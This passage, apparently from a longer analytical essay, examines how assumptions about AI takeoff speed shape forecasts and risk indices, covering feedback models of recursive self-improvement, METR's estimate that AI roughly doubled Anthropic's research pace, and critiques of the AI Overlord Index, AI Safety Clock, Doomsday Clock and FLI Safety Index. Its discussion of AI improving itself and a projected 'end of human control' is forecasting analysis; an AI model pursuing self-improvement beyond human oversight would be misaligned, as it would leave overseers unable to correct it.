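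For any r above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, about 3.4 years at r = 2. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Since nothing physical becomes infinite, r would have to fall at some point, but the model doesn't predict when.

That is one of several reasons to distrust it over long stretches. Another is that AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each cost 1 unit, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only from 2 units to 1.01, and further progress on the cheap process can save at most another 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues expect such partial improvements to produce "growth spurts" that stall when the part AI hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck.

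The assumption about hardware is also doubtful. Researchers have to run experiments, and better ideas may not be much use without more chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that past improvements in algorithms helped mostly at large scale. If that pattern holds, a new algorithm could go unused until someone builds the data centre it needs. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because the number of chips kept growing, and they might find other kinds if it stopped.

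### Models of takeoff and timelines

Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to calculate takeoff speed from the computing power that AI needs. Its most important input for speed is the gap in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and training AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000. AI would cross that gap in four years if effective compute grew tenfold every year, or in two if it grew a hundredfold. In the model, growth accelerates during the crossing because spending rises as AI becomes useful and AI does more and more of the research on chips and software. Davidson put about 50% on a takeoff of under three years and about 25% on one of under a year. No one has measured the gap, and the same equations give quite different results if it is assumed to be a factor of 100 or of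 a million.

Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, later focused on software alone in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They ran many simulations, drawing r and other inputs from ranges they considered plausible. The range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These percentages summarize what two well-informed people believe. The range for r runs from far below 1 to far above it, which means the historical data hadn't settled whether progress would speed up at all.

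The debate over when advanced AI will arrive shows how an assumption of this kind can overwhelm the data. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The project supported it with a forecast based partly on extending the trend in METR's time horizon. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* that assuming this faster-than-exponential curve largely determined the forecast in advance.

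The arithmetic supports him. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take 60 months. The horizon becomes infinite after five years wherever it started. Take a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and two possible starting points:

| Horizon today | Steady doubling every 6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
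|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 32 months |
| 1 minute | 80 months | 45 months |

Starting from a minute instead of an hour, a sixtyfold difference in the evidence, delays the target by three years with steady doubling and by about 13 months with the faster curve.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and changed the model, but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would in effect have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. He also argued that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. These are decent reasons to expect doublings to get shorter eventually, but they don't justify the assumptions that set the forecast's date, which are that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and that the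 shortening begins now.

At the end of 2025 the group replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI gradually takes over coding and then research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Whether takeoff is fast in this model depends largely on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. The model's median date for the full automation of coding was a few years later than before, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Opinion then shifted back toward earlier dates. In November 2026 Mother Jones quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". According to the magazine, the most influential new evidence for this shift was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

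### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

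The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that the newer rate was 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). So in 12 months the company made about as much progress as it would have made in 23 months at the old pace (18 to 34 months across the interval). METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

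The choice of analysis matters about as much as the statistical error. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The result also depends on models Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had given when it released Haiku 5.5.

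METR looked for the cause of the acceleration and was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

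Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement instead of its evidence. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the document "is missing too much". The magazine also reports that one of the document's co-authors received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR takes no money from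 AI companies but depends on them for access.

Mother Jones describes less dramatic evidence from OpenAI research with richer public data. A metric similar to METR's showed only a small increase in the rate of progress of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI's researchers still found AI very useful in their work. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, or its index may behave differently, but two companies are too few to tell.

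### Anthropic's other measures

Anthropic has also produced much larger estimates. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite two other figures, a self-reported fourfold gain among engineers using Claude Mythos Preview and an eightfold rise between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 in the lines of code each engineer merged per day.

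A twelvefold gain for one person and a 1.9-fold gain for the company are compatible because they measure different things. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. In its account, engineering is only part of researchers' work, and that work is only one input to better algorithms, because experiments also need chips. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from bigger training runs and more data. For example, if algorithms supply 70% of progress and improve 25% faster, overall progress is 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.25, or about 1.18, times as fast.

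Of these figures, METR's is the best measure of acceleration because it measures research output rather than how productive people felt. But none of them measures r. If a company hands a large share of its research to AI, its research input jumps, and progress speeds up whatever r is. If research input quadrupled overnight, the pace of progress would quadruple at both r = 0.7 and r = 2. It would then decline at r = 0.7, as ideas became harder to find, but keep rising at r = 2. A year of faster progress during the handover would look much the same in both cases.

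METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, which counts somewhat against predictions of a quick stall. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, it had little confidence in the conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask more directly whether AI capabilities could accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. METR's result doesn't establish such acceleration, because Anthropic's computing power and staff also grew while its models improved.

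Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is close to r in the feedback model. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency would double research effort. The last two terms would then multiply to 1, and the condition would reduce to r > 1.

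Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has too, so they set the return to research at 1. They set the third term at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch index rise with computing power. The condition then holds if the middle term exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

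Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave engineers no speed-up and that the later one gave them the fourfold speed-up from Anthropic's survey. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the 15% threshold, so the feedback did not sustain itself over that period, even using a survey figure that they think is very likely too high.

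That is reassuring, but not by much. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. The other inputs are shaky as well. They list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If we keep their assumption that research effort triples every year, each estimate implies its own r, and the feedback model turns that into a time for ten doublings:

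| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training, at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 20 years |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 | 10 years |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | 7 years |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 3.2 years |

So the choice among published estimates of a single input can put r above or below 1. Part of the spread comes from researchers measuring different stages of training, and better data could reduce it. Estimates of how fast research effort is growing are no more certain. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while algorithms improve at the old rate, the true r is lower than the values in the table.

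Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones don't. METR's result is about well-specified tasks, so even an undisputed doubling on them wouldn't show how fast AI is gaining the abilities that most worry people. Cunningham works at METR, so the two studies aren't fully independent, although their conclusions differ somewhat.

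### When an assumption becomes evidence

Data may eventually settle part of this dispute, and a publisher who waits until then to decide what counts as settled will be tempted to choose whatever suits the headline. Anthropic's experience shows that fixing a threshold in advance helps but isn't enough. The company had committed to taking specific safety measures by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company put the central estimate just below two in a private version and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed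 that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The factor of 2 was clear. What remained open was which measurement would decide the matter, how to treat an estimate whose interval includes the threshold, and who would make the call. An index publisher can deal with all of these in a rule written down before the data arrive. A contested parameter would move into the evidence score only when it met four conditions:

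1. Before anyone has the result, people from each of the main worldviews have agreed on a measurement that would settle the parameter.
2. At least two teams that don't depend on each other have made the measurement, at more than one developer, and have published enough for outsiders to check it.
3. Moving the parameter from one end of its 95% interval to the other changes the index by no more than a stated amount, say 5 points out of 100.
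4. The result has held up through two successive revisions of the index.

If a later measurement falls outside the interval, the parameter goes back to being an assumption until the publisher can explain why.

r is far from meeting this rule. Nobody has yet observed AI research that runs without people, and estimates from earlier data fall on both sides of 1. The current pace of progress at the leading developers is a better candidate, and concerned and sceptical readers might well accept a benchmark index as a measure of it. But METR's estimate of 1.9 fails the second condition, because outsiders can't see most of the evidence and the only comparable result, from OpenAI, is much smaller. Until that changes, a publisher can report 1.9 with its interval beside the index and keep it out of the evidence score.

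"Takeoff speed" covers both how much AI speeds up research today and what would happen after full automation. It helps to treat these as separate parameters from the start, because a publisher who enters them as one number may treat good evidence about the present as evidence about the future. Data can also narrow the range of a parameter without settling its value. If full automation came and the first doubling took twelve months and the second took eight, after correcting for any new chips, the publisher could drop r = 0.7 and keep the higher values in dispute.

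The rule decides only where a number belongs in the calculation. A publisher can still show from the first day what the index would be at r = 2, and governments don't have to wait for r to enter the evidence score before preparing for that possibility. If they did have to wait, the rule might be too slow, because at r = 2 all ten doublings take 3.3 years and two yearly revisions would use up most of that time.

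## Where assumptions enter a published score

The AI Overlord Index for November 2026 is a convenient example because it publishes enough figures for anyone to recompute its score. It has no special authority, and its publisher, Bureau of AI, is a little-known AI governance website that explains its method only to readers who fill in a form. The issue opens with December 2031 as the "projected end of human control" and puts the score, 40.5 out of 100, underneath.

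### Recomputing the score

The index has 12 measures grouped into five parts, each scored from 0 (the day ChatGPT launched) to 100 (AI effectively in charge). A weighted arithmetic mean combines the parts. These are the figures for October 2026, the latest month in the issue:

| Part | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | 32% | 65.3 | 20.9 |
| What AI can do | 22% | 51.0 | 11.2 |
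| How much people lean on it | 20% | 24.8 | 5.0 |
| What AI broke | 14% | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Money and compute | 12% | 54.3 | 6.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 45.9 |

The total matches the figure that the publisher labels "before brakes". The brakes are the AI rules in force, which have a gauge of their own. In October the gauge stood at 39.2 and the rules took 5.4 points off the score. The public figures don't include the rule that turns 39.2 into 5.4, but they do include the index, the score before brakes and the gauge for 13 months, and one simple formula fits all of them:

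index = score before brakes × (1 − 0.3 × gauge / 100)

For October 2026 the formula gives 45.9 × (1 − 0.1176), or 40.5. It matches ten of the 13 months to one decimal place and misses the other three by 0.1, which rounding can explain. It is still an inference, because the gauge only moved between 31.7 and 39.2 over those months and a more complicated rule could give the same results in that range.

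Anyone can look up which rules are in force, so the gauge could rest largely on evidence. The 0.3 is a contested parameter because it is a judgement about how well the rules work. A reader who thinks the rules work twice as well would use 0.6 and get an index of 35.1, while one who thinks they achieve nothing would use 0 and get 45.9.

The coefficient can determine whether the index rises or falls. In January 2026, the gauge rose from 31.7 to 39.0 and the score before brakes rose from 33.5 to 34.2, but the published index fell from 30.3 to 30.2. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would have risen by about 0.4 points.

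If the inferred formula is right, the top of the scale is also odd. With the gauge at 39.2, the index can reach 100 only when the score before brakes reaches 113, well past the point where the scale puts AI in charge. If the publisher caps every part at 100, the index can't go above 88 unless some rules are repealed.

### What the published range leaves out

Bureau of AI tests its score by moving the weights by up to 10 points, and reports that 80% of the results fall between 37.8 and 43.5. That is about the spread one would expect, since moving 10 points of weight from "What AI broke" to "What AI does on its own" raises the index to 44.8, and moving 10 points the other way lowers it to 36.2.

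This test keeps everything else fixed, including the use of an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean of the same five scores, with the same weights and deduction for rules, gives 36.3. Converting the scores to safety values before taking the geometric mean, so that the most dangerous parts count for more, gives 43.2.

The upper anchor is harder to test because nobody has seen the situation it describes. One of the publisher's findings is that courts had caught material made up by AI 2,282 times since ChatGPT launched. It is hard to imagine how many such cases would amount to AI being in charge of anything. Another finding is that one in four US businesses uses AI, but people could still be making the decisions even if every business used it. A crude test is to move the anchor and recalculate the index. The index should be 50.6 if AI would be in charge at what is now 80, or 32.4 if that point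 is at what is now 125.

These choices affect the date as well. The publisher assumes that the index will keep rising at the pace of the last 12 months, which was 11.5 points. The remaining 59.5 points would then take 5.2 years. Changing one choice at a time gives the following results:

| What changes | Index | Reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | December 2031 |
| Weights, low end of the published range | 37.8 | March 2032 |
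| Weights, high end of the published range | 43.5 | September 2031 |
| Coefficient for rules of 0 | 45.9 | September 2030 |
| Coefficient for rules of 0.6 | 35.1 | Late 2033 |
| Upper anchor at what is now 80 | 50.6 | March 2030 |
| Upper anchor at what is now 125 | 32.4 | February 2034 |
| Same growth factor each year, not the same number of points | 40.5 | July 2029 |

The published range therefore covers the choice of weights, which matters least to the date. Changing the weights moves the date by only six months, compared with more than three years for the coefficient and almost four for the anchor. The six-month figure is an understatement because it assumes the index rises 11.5 points a year under any weights. Different weights would also have changed last year's readings, and if the yearly rise changed in proportion to the index, the gap would be about 15 months.

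The comparison also depends on how much each choice is varied. Nobody has shown that an anchor of 80 is as plausible as a 10-point change in a weight. But the publisher gives no reason to think the anchor is more certain than the weights. A reader who sees "37.8 to 43.5" will probably take that range for the uncertainty in the whole index.

Bureau of AI already publishes a second date, September 2030, which assumes that no AI rules are in force and so corresponds to a coefficient of 0. It presents this as the date for a world without rules, but someone who thinks the existing rules are useless would also apply it to the present world.

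### Why a straight line is a takeoff assumption

Projecting last year's pace adds an assumption to the data, even though it looks cautious. The index rose from 29.0 to 40.5, which is an increase of 11.5 points or a factor of 1.4, and the publisher has to decide which of the two will continue. Assuming that the index keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 each year, rather than by 11.5 points, brings the projected date forward by almost two and a half years.

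The index's history does not settle the matter:

| Year to October | Index at start and end | Rise in points | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.1 to 8.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 8.9 to 29.0 | 20.1 | 3.3 |
| 2026 | 29.0 to 40.5 | 11.5 | 1.4 |

Neither column gives steady projections. Applied to the data for October 2025, the straight-line method would have predicted 49 for October 2026 and put the end of human control in April 2029. A constant growth factor would have predicted about 94, with the index reaching 100 in November 2026. The actual reading was 40.5, below both predictions but much closer to the straight-line one. This is some evidence for the straight-line method, but it covers only one year, and 2025 may have been unusual for reasons unrelated to AI. The publisher adds measures to the index when their data begin. In January 2025, when it added data from OpenRouter, a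 service that gives access to many AI models, the index jumped from 11.5 to 15.0.

The method also makes the projected date volatile. In October 2026 the index rose by 0.8 points, but the date moved later by a month because a 1.2-point rise from a year earlier had dropped out of the 12-month window.

The larger problem is that the straight line assumes a takeoff speed, even though the publisher never chose a value for it. On this projection the index passes 90 in early 2031. By the publisher's own definition, AI would then be close to being in charge, and it would presumably be doing much of the research on its successors. Yet the projection has the index rising in that year at the same pace as in 2026, so it assumes that AI research done by AI will not make the index rise faster.

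The feedback model shows roughly what the assumption implies for an indicator of software capability, if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The meaning of a straight line depends on the indicator's scale. On a linear scale, it means that each doubling of capability takes twice as long as the one before, which happens at r = 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, it means that capability doubles at regular intervals, which happens at r = 1. The overall index mixes capability with spending, court cases and business surveys, so no single r describes it.

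If r is above 1, the line should bend upwards once AI takes over the research. Even a mild bend would change when the index reaches 100. Starting from last year's pace, it would get there around November 2030 if each further 10 points took 10% less time than the previous 10, and around June 2033 if each took 10% longer.

### Stated weights and actual influence

In a weighted mean, the weights determine how many points on one part offset a point on another. The AI Overlord Index gives "What AI does on its own" a weight of 32% and "Money and compute" a weight of 12%, so one point on the first makes up for about 2.7 points on the second. A 32% weight doesn't mean that the part accounts for 32% of the result, because its influence also depends on how much its score varies and whether it moves together with the others.

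Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a weight of one third each. They measure the influence of an indicator xᵢ on an index y by

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

This is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if xᵢ were held constant. When the relation is linear, it equals the squared correlation between the index and xᵢ.

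Suppose first that the three indicators are unrelated, and that publications have a variance of 7 while teaching and administration each have a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variation in the ratings, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each, so staff who publish a lot will rank highest almost regardless of their teaching. (The 2011 text gives 1/63 for teaching and administration, which must be an error, since the shares of unrelated indicators add up to 1.)

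Even if the dean rescaled the indicators so that all three varied equally, a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration would give each of them an influence of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications. These shares add up to more than 1 because the correlated indicators partly explain the same variation. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publishing, although the formula weights them equally.

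Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that stated weights hardly ever matched actual influence. In most cases, correlations among the indicators meant that no set of positive weights could have given them the importance the developers intended. A whole group of indicators can also carry a quarter of the weight but have almost no influence if its score barely varies.

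An AI risk index can't use this measure in quite the same way, because it has one world to score instead of many countries or professors. The variation has to come from changes over time. Most indicators of AI have gone up since 2022, so they correlate strongly with the index and with one another, whatever their weights. It is more informative to ask what produced a particular change. For October 2026 the calculation is short:

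| Part | Stated weight | Share of the score before brakes | Share of October's rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | 32% | 46% | 68% |
| What AI can do | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| How much people lean on it | 20% | 11% | −2% |
| What AI broke | 14% | 5% | −2% |
| Money and compute | 12% | 14% | 36% |

The part with the smallest weight produced over a third of the rise, and the part with the second-largest weight produced none of it. Epoch AI had scored ten models released that month, and none beat the earlier best. A measure that tracks the best model so far stays flat until a model sets a new record and then jumps, so each part's share of the rise could be very different in another month. "How much people lean on it" and "What AI broke" together have over a third of the weight, but they contribute only 16% of the total because their scores are low.

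Those low scores depend on the anchors, which act as a second, hidden set of weights. On an index out of 100, an increase of Δv in an indicator with weight w and anchors L and U adds

100 × w × Δv / (U − L)

points. Halving the distance between the anchors has the same effect on this increase as doubling the weight. Take METR's time horizon with a weight of 10% and a scale that starts at zero. One extra hour adds 1.25 points if the upper anchor is at 8 hours and only 0.25 points if it is at 40.

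In *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues changed only the upper and lower limits of the scales in two indices that rank countries, one on environmental performance and one on digital development. The data and stated weights stayed the same, but the rankings changed considerably, and indicators with narrower ranges gained influence. They identified another 15 indices that use limits of this kind and could have the same problem.

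In the AI Overlord Index, halving the range for "What AI broke" would raise that part's score from 16.5 to 33.0 and the index from 40.5 to 42.5. Doubling the part's weight without reducing the others would raise the index by the same amount. So it makes little sense to test the weights while treating the anchors as settled.

### Clocks that run on judgement

Readers who disagree with the coefficient of 0.3 can replace it, but they can't adjust the AI Safety Clock in the same way. IMD (2026) moved the clock from 20 to 18 minutes to midnight in March 2026, and it was still at 18 in September.

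IMD tracks AI's sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how far it works without people) and execution (what it can do in the world). According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, a private dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their own assessments. IMD also gives reasons for each move of the clock. Its reasons for the March 2026 move included four leading models released within 25 days, AI agents built into Windows, and the growing use of AI in weapons. However, IMD does not publish a score for any of the three aspects, a set of weights, or a rule for converting scores into minutes.

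This makes it impossible to work out what any single development contributed. IMD says effective regulation could slow the clock or turn it back, and it reports that the European Union had begun enforcing its AI Act. That enforcement may have kept a three-minute move down to two, or it may have had no effect.

IMD explains on the page that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans. Taken literally, this assumes a form of aggregation in which a low value for execution holds the whole reading down, much as it would in a geometric mean. It is unclear whether the experts apply this when they set the clock. IMD also describes execution in one place as the ability to perform physical tasks and in another extends it to social networks. Under the first meaning, an AI that could only write software and messages would look fairly harmless.

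The clock doesn't account for takeoff speed separately either. An expert who expects AI to improve itself within months will want the hand closer to midnight than one who has read the same news but expects this to take decades. If, between September 2025 and March 2026, the experts had become more worried about a fast takeoff, that alone could have moved the clock by two minutes.

IMD is modest about what the minutes mean, comparing predictions of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. It has also named some factors that could affect the next move, such as autonomous systems that operate continuously across organisations with little oversight. Naming them beforehand is good practice, though IMD hasn't committed to a number of minutes for any of them.

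The Doomsday Clock combines even more, because AI is only one of its subjects. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) records the move from 89 to 85 seconds in January 2026 and calls for limits on nuclear arsenals, international guidelines on AI and agreements on biological threats. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) also lists climate change among the reasons, as well as the possible creation of "mirror life", synthetic organisms built as molecular mirror images of natural ones. The concerns about AI were that it amplifies disinformation and that countries are building it into their defences. The clock combines all these subjects into a single reading, so nobody can say how much of the four-second change was due to AI.

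Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* quotes an organiser who asks the experts to put nuance aside and decide whether things are getting better or worse, a task the organiser calls very uncomfortable. The interview in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* similarly describes the board as judging whether humanity is safer or in more danger than in earlier years. Before 1973, the Bulletin's founding editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, made the decision himself, in consultation with advisers.

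A judgement about direction is easier to defend than one about level. Two experts can agree that the past year made things worse and still disagree enormously about how bad they are. But when each setting starts from the last, the level depends on a chain of comparisons that different people, with different dangers in mind, have made since the clock was set at seven minutes in 1947. The 85-second setting shows that the board thinks things have got worse, but readers can't tell from it what the board would conclude if AI progress turned out to be slow.

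### How a D+ becomes part of a C+

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on judgement too, but it divides the judgement into pieces and publishes some of them. It grades the safety practices of companies, so it measures how well they manage danger and not how much danger there is. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+:

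| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) |

The existential safety domain covers a company's plans, research and internal controls for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored higher in it than Anthropic, which received a D+.

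The Institute gave the evidence to seven expert reviewers, who graded each company in the domains they knew about. It set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. It then averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, using the American scale on which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each letter in the table covers a band of scores but converts to the lowest score in that band, so the six letters average 2.55 although the overall score is 2.66.

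The index averages its six domains equally, so existential safety makes up one sixth of the total. Openness about products and policies therefore counts as much as a credible plan for AI that people may be unable to control, and Anthropic's B+ for the first helps offset its D+ for the second. If existential safety had half the weight and the other five domains shared the rest equally, Anthropic's overall grade would be a C. If no company's overall grade could exceed the grade for its weakest domain, Anthropic would get a D+. Readers who expect a fast takeoff will probably find one sixth far too low, while those who think such AI is centuries away may find it more than enough.

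Assumptions also enter through individual indicators. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company that considers the ban unnecessary might lose marks for that opinion, however much information it shares.

Converting scores to letter grades magnifies small differences. OpenAI scored 2.28 and fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. The Institute also added indicators on major safety incidents and military uses of AI between the two editions, so part of any change since the winter may come from the new indicators.

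When reviewers set the weights themselves, an expert who finds one alarming fact in a long file can give it the importance it deserves, which a fixed formula would not allow. But because the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, a reader can't separate what the reviewers saw from what they believe about AI. A domain grade of D+ can come from a panel that agrees the work is poor, or from one reviewer who gives a B and another who gives an F, since those average 1.5. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names, would distinguish these cases.

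## Fixed, conditional and averaged readings

A publisher whose readers disagree about takeoff speed has to decide how much of that disagreement to show, and can choose among four designs.

In a fixed design, the publisher calculates the reading under a single named worldview, called the reference worldview. In a conditional design, the publisher gives a separate reading for each of several worldviews. In an averaged design, the publisher assigns each worldview a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), multiplies each conditional reading by its credence and adds up the results. In a reader-set design, the publisher provides the formula and readers enter their own values.

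The AI Overlord Index is close to a fixed design. Its publisher uses one coefficient for AI rules and one pace of growth, but doesn't present them as a worldview that others might reject.

### A small invented index

An invented index shows how the designs differ. Its evidence score, E, is 50 out of 100, and its reading is

E × L / (L + T)

T is the takeoff time in years, from when AI automates AI research to when it far exceeds human ability. L is the number of years institutions need to notice a danger and respond, which the example sets at 3. If takeoff is almost instant, institutions have no time to act and the reading is close to E. If T equals L, the reading is half of E, and it approaches zero as T increases.

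With L at 3, takeoff times of 0.5, 3 and 10 years give conditional readings of 42.9, 25 and 11.5. But L is an assumption too:

| Takeoff time | L = 1 year | L = 3 years | L = 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 33.3 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 3 years | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| 10 years | 4.5 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

T and L affect the reading only through their ratio, so two people can get the same reading while disagreeing about both assumptions. Someone who expects a six-year takeoff and a six-year response gets 25, as does someone who expects three years for each.

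The formula is also built on the contested assumption that a slow takeoff is nearly safe, so none of the nine readings in the table reflects the view of someone who fears a gradual loss of control. A conditional design covers only the disagreements that its formula can represent.

A fixed design can still be useful for tracking changes over time. If the evidence score rises from 50 to 55, the three readings with L at 3 rise to 47.1, 27.5 and 12.7, an increase of 10% in each case. In this index, then, the choice of reference worldview affects the level but not the percentage change, as long as the publisher keeps the same one.

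### The dispute returns in the credences

Suppose the publisher gives the three takeoff times credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The averaged reading is

0.3 × 42.9 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.3 × 11.5 = 26.3

Someone who finds a fast takeoff more likely might use credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and get 34.4 from the same evidence. With the original credences, the evidence score would have to rise from 50 to about 65 to give that result. An averaged design therefore moves the argument about takeoff speed into the credences, where readers may be less likely to look for it.

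The order of the calculation also matters. If a publisher averages the takeoff times first and then applies the formula once, credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an average takeoff time of 4.35 years and a reading of 20.4, almost six points below the 26.3 obtained by averaging the readings. The gap arises because the reading falls steeply as takeoff goes from six months to three years and much less steeply after that, so the long takeoff raises the average time more than it lowers the average reading. If the aim is to average over worldviews, 26.3 is correct, because nobody in the example expects a takeoff of 4.35 years.

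Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the average still depends partly on who draws up the list of worldviews. With equal weights, the average for the three takeoff times is 26.5. If the publisher adds a fourth worldview with a takeoff of 15 years and a reading of 8.3, the average drops to 21.9, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Pooling probabilities

Some risk readings are probabilities, and publishers combine these in more than one way. For example, if a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster puts it at 20%, the arithmetic mean is about 10%. Those two estimates are close to the final medians in the adversarial collaboration.

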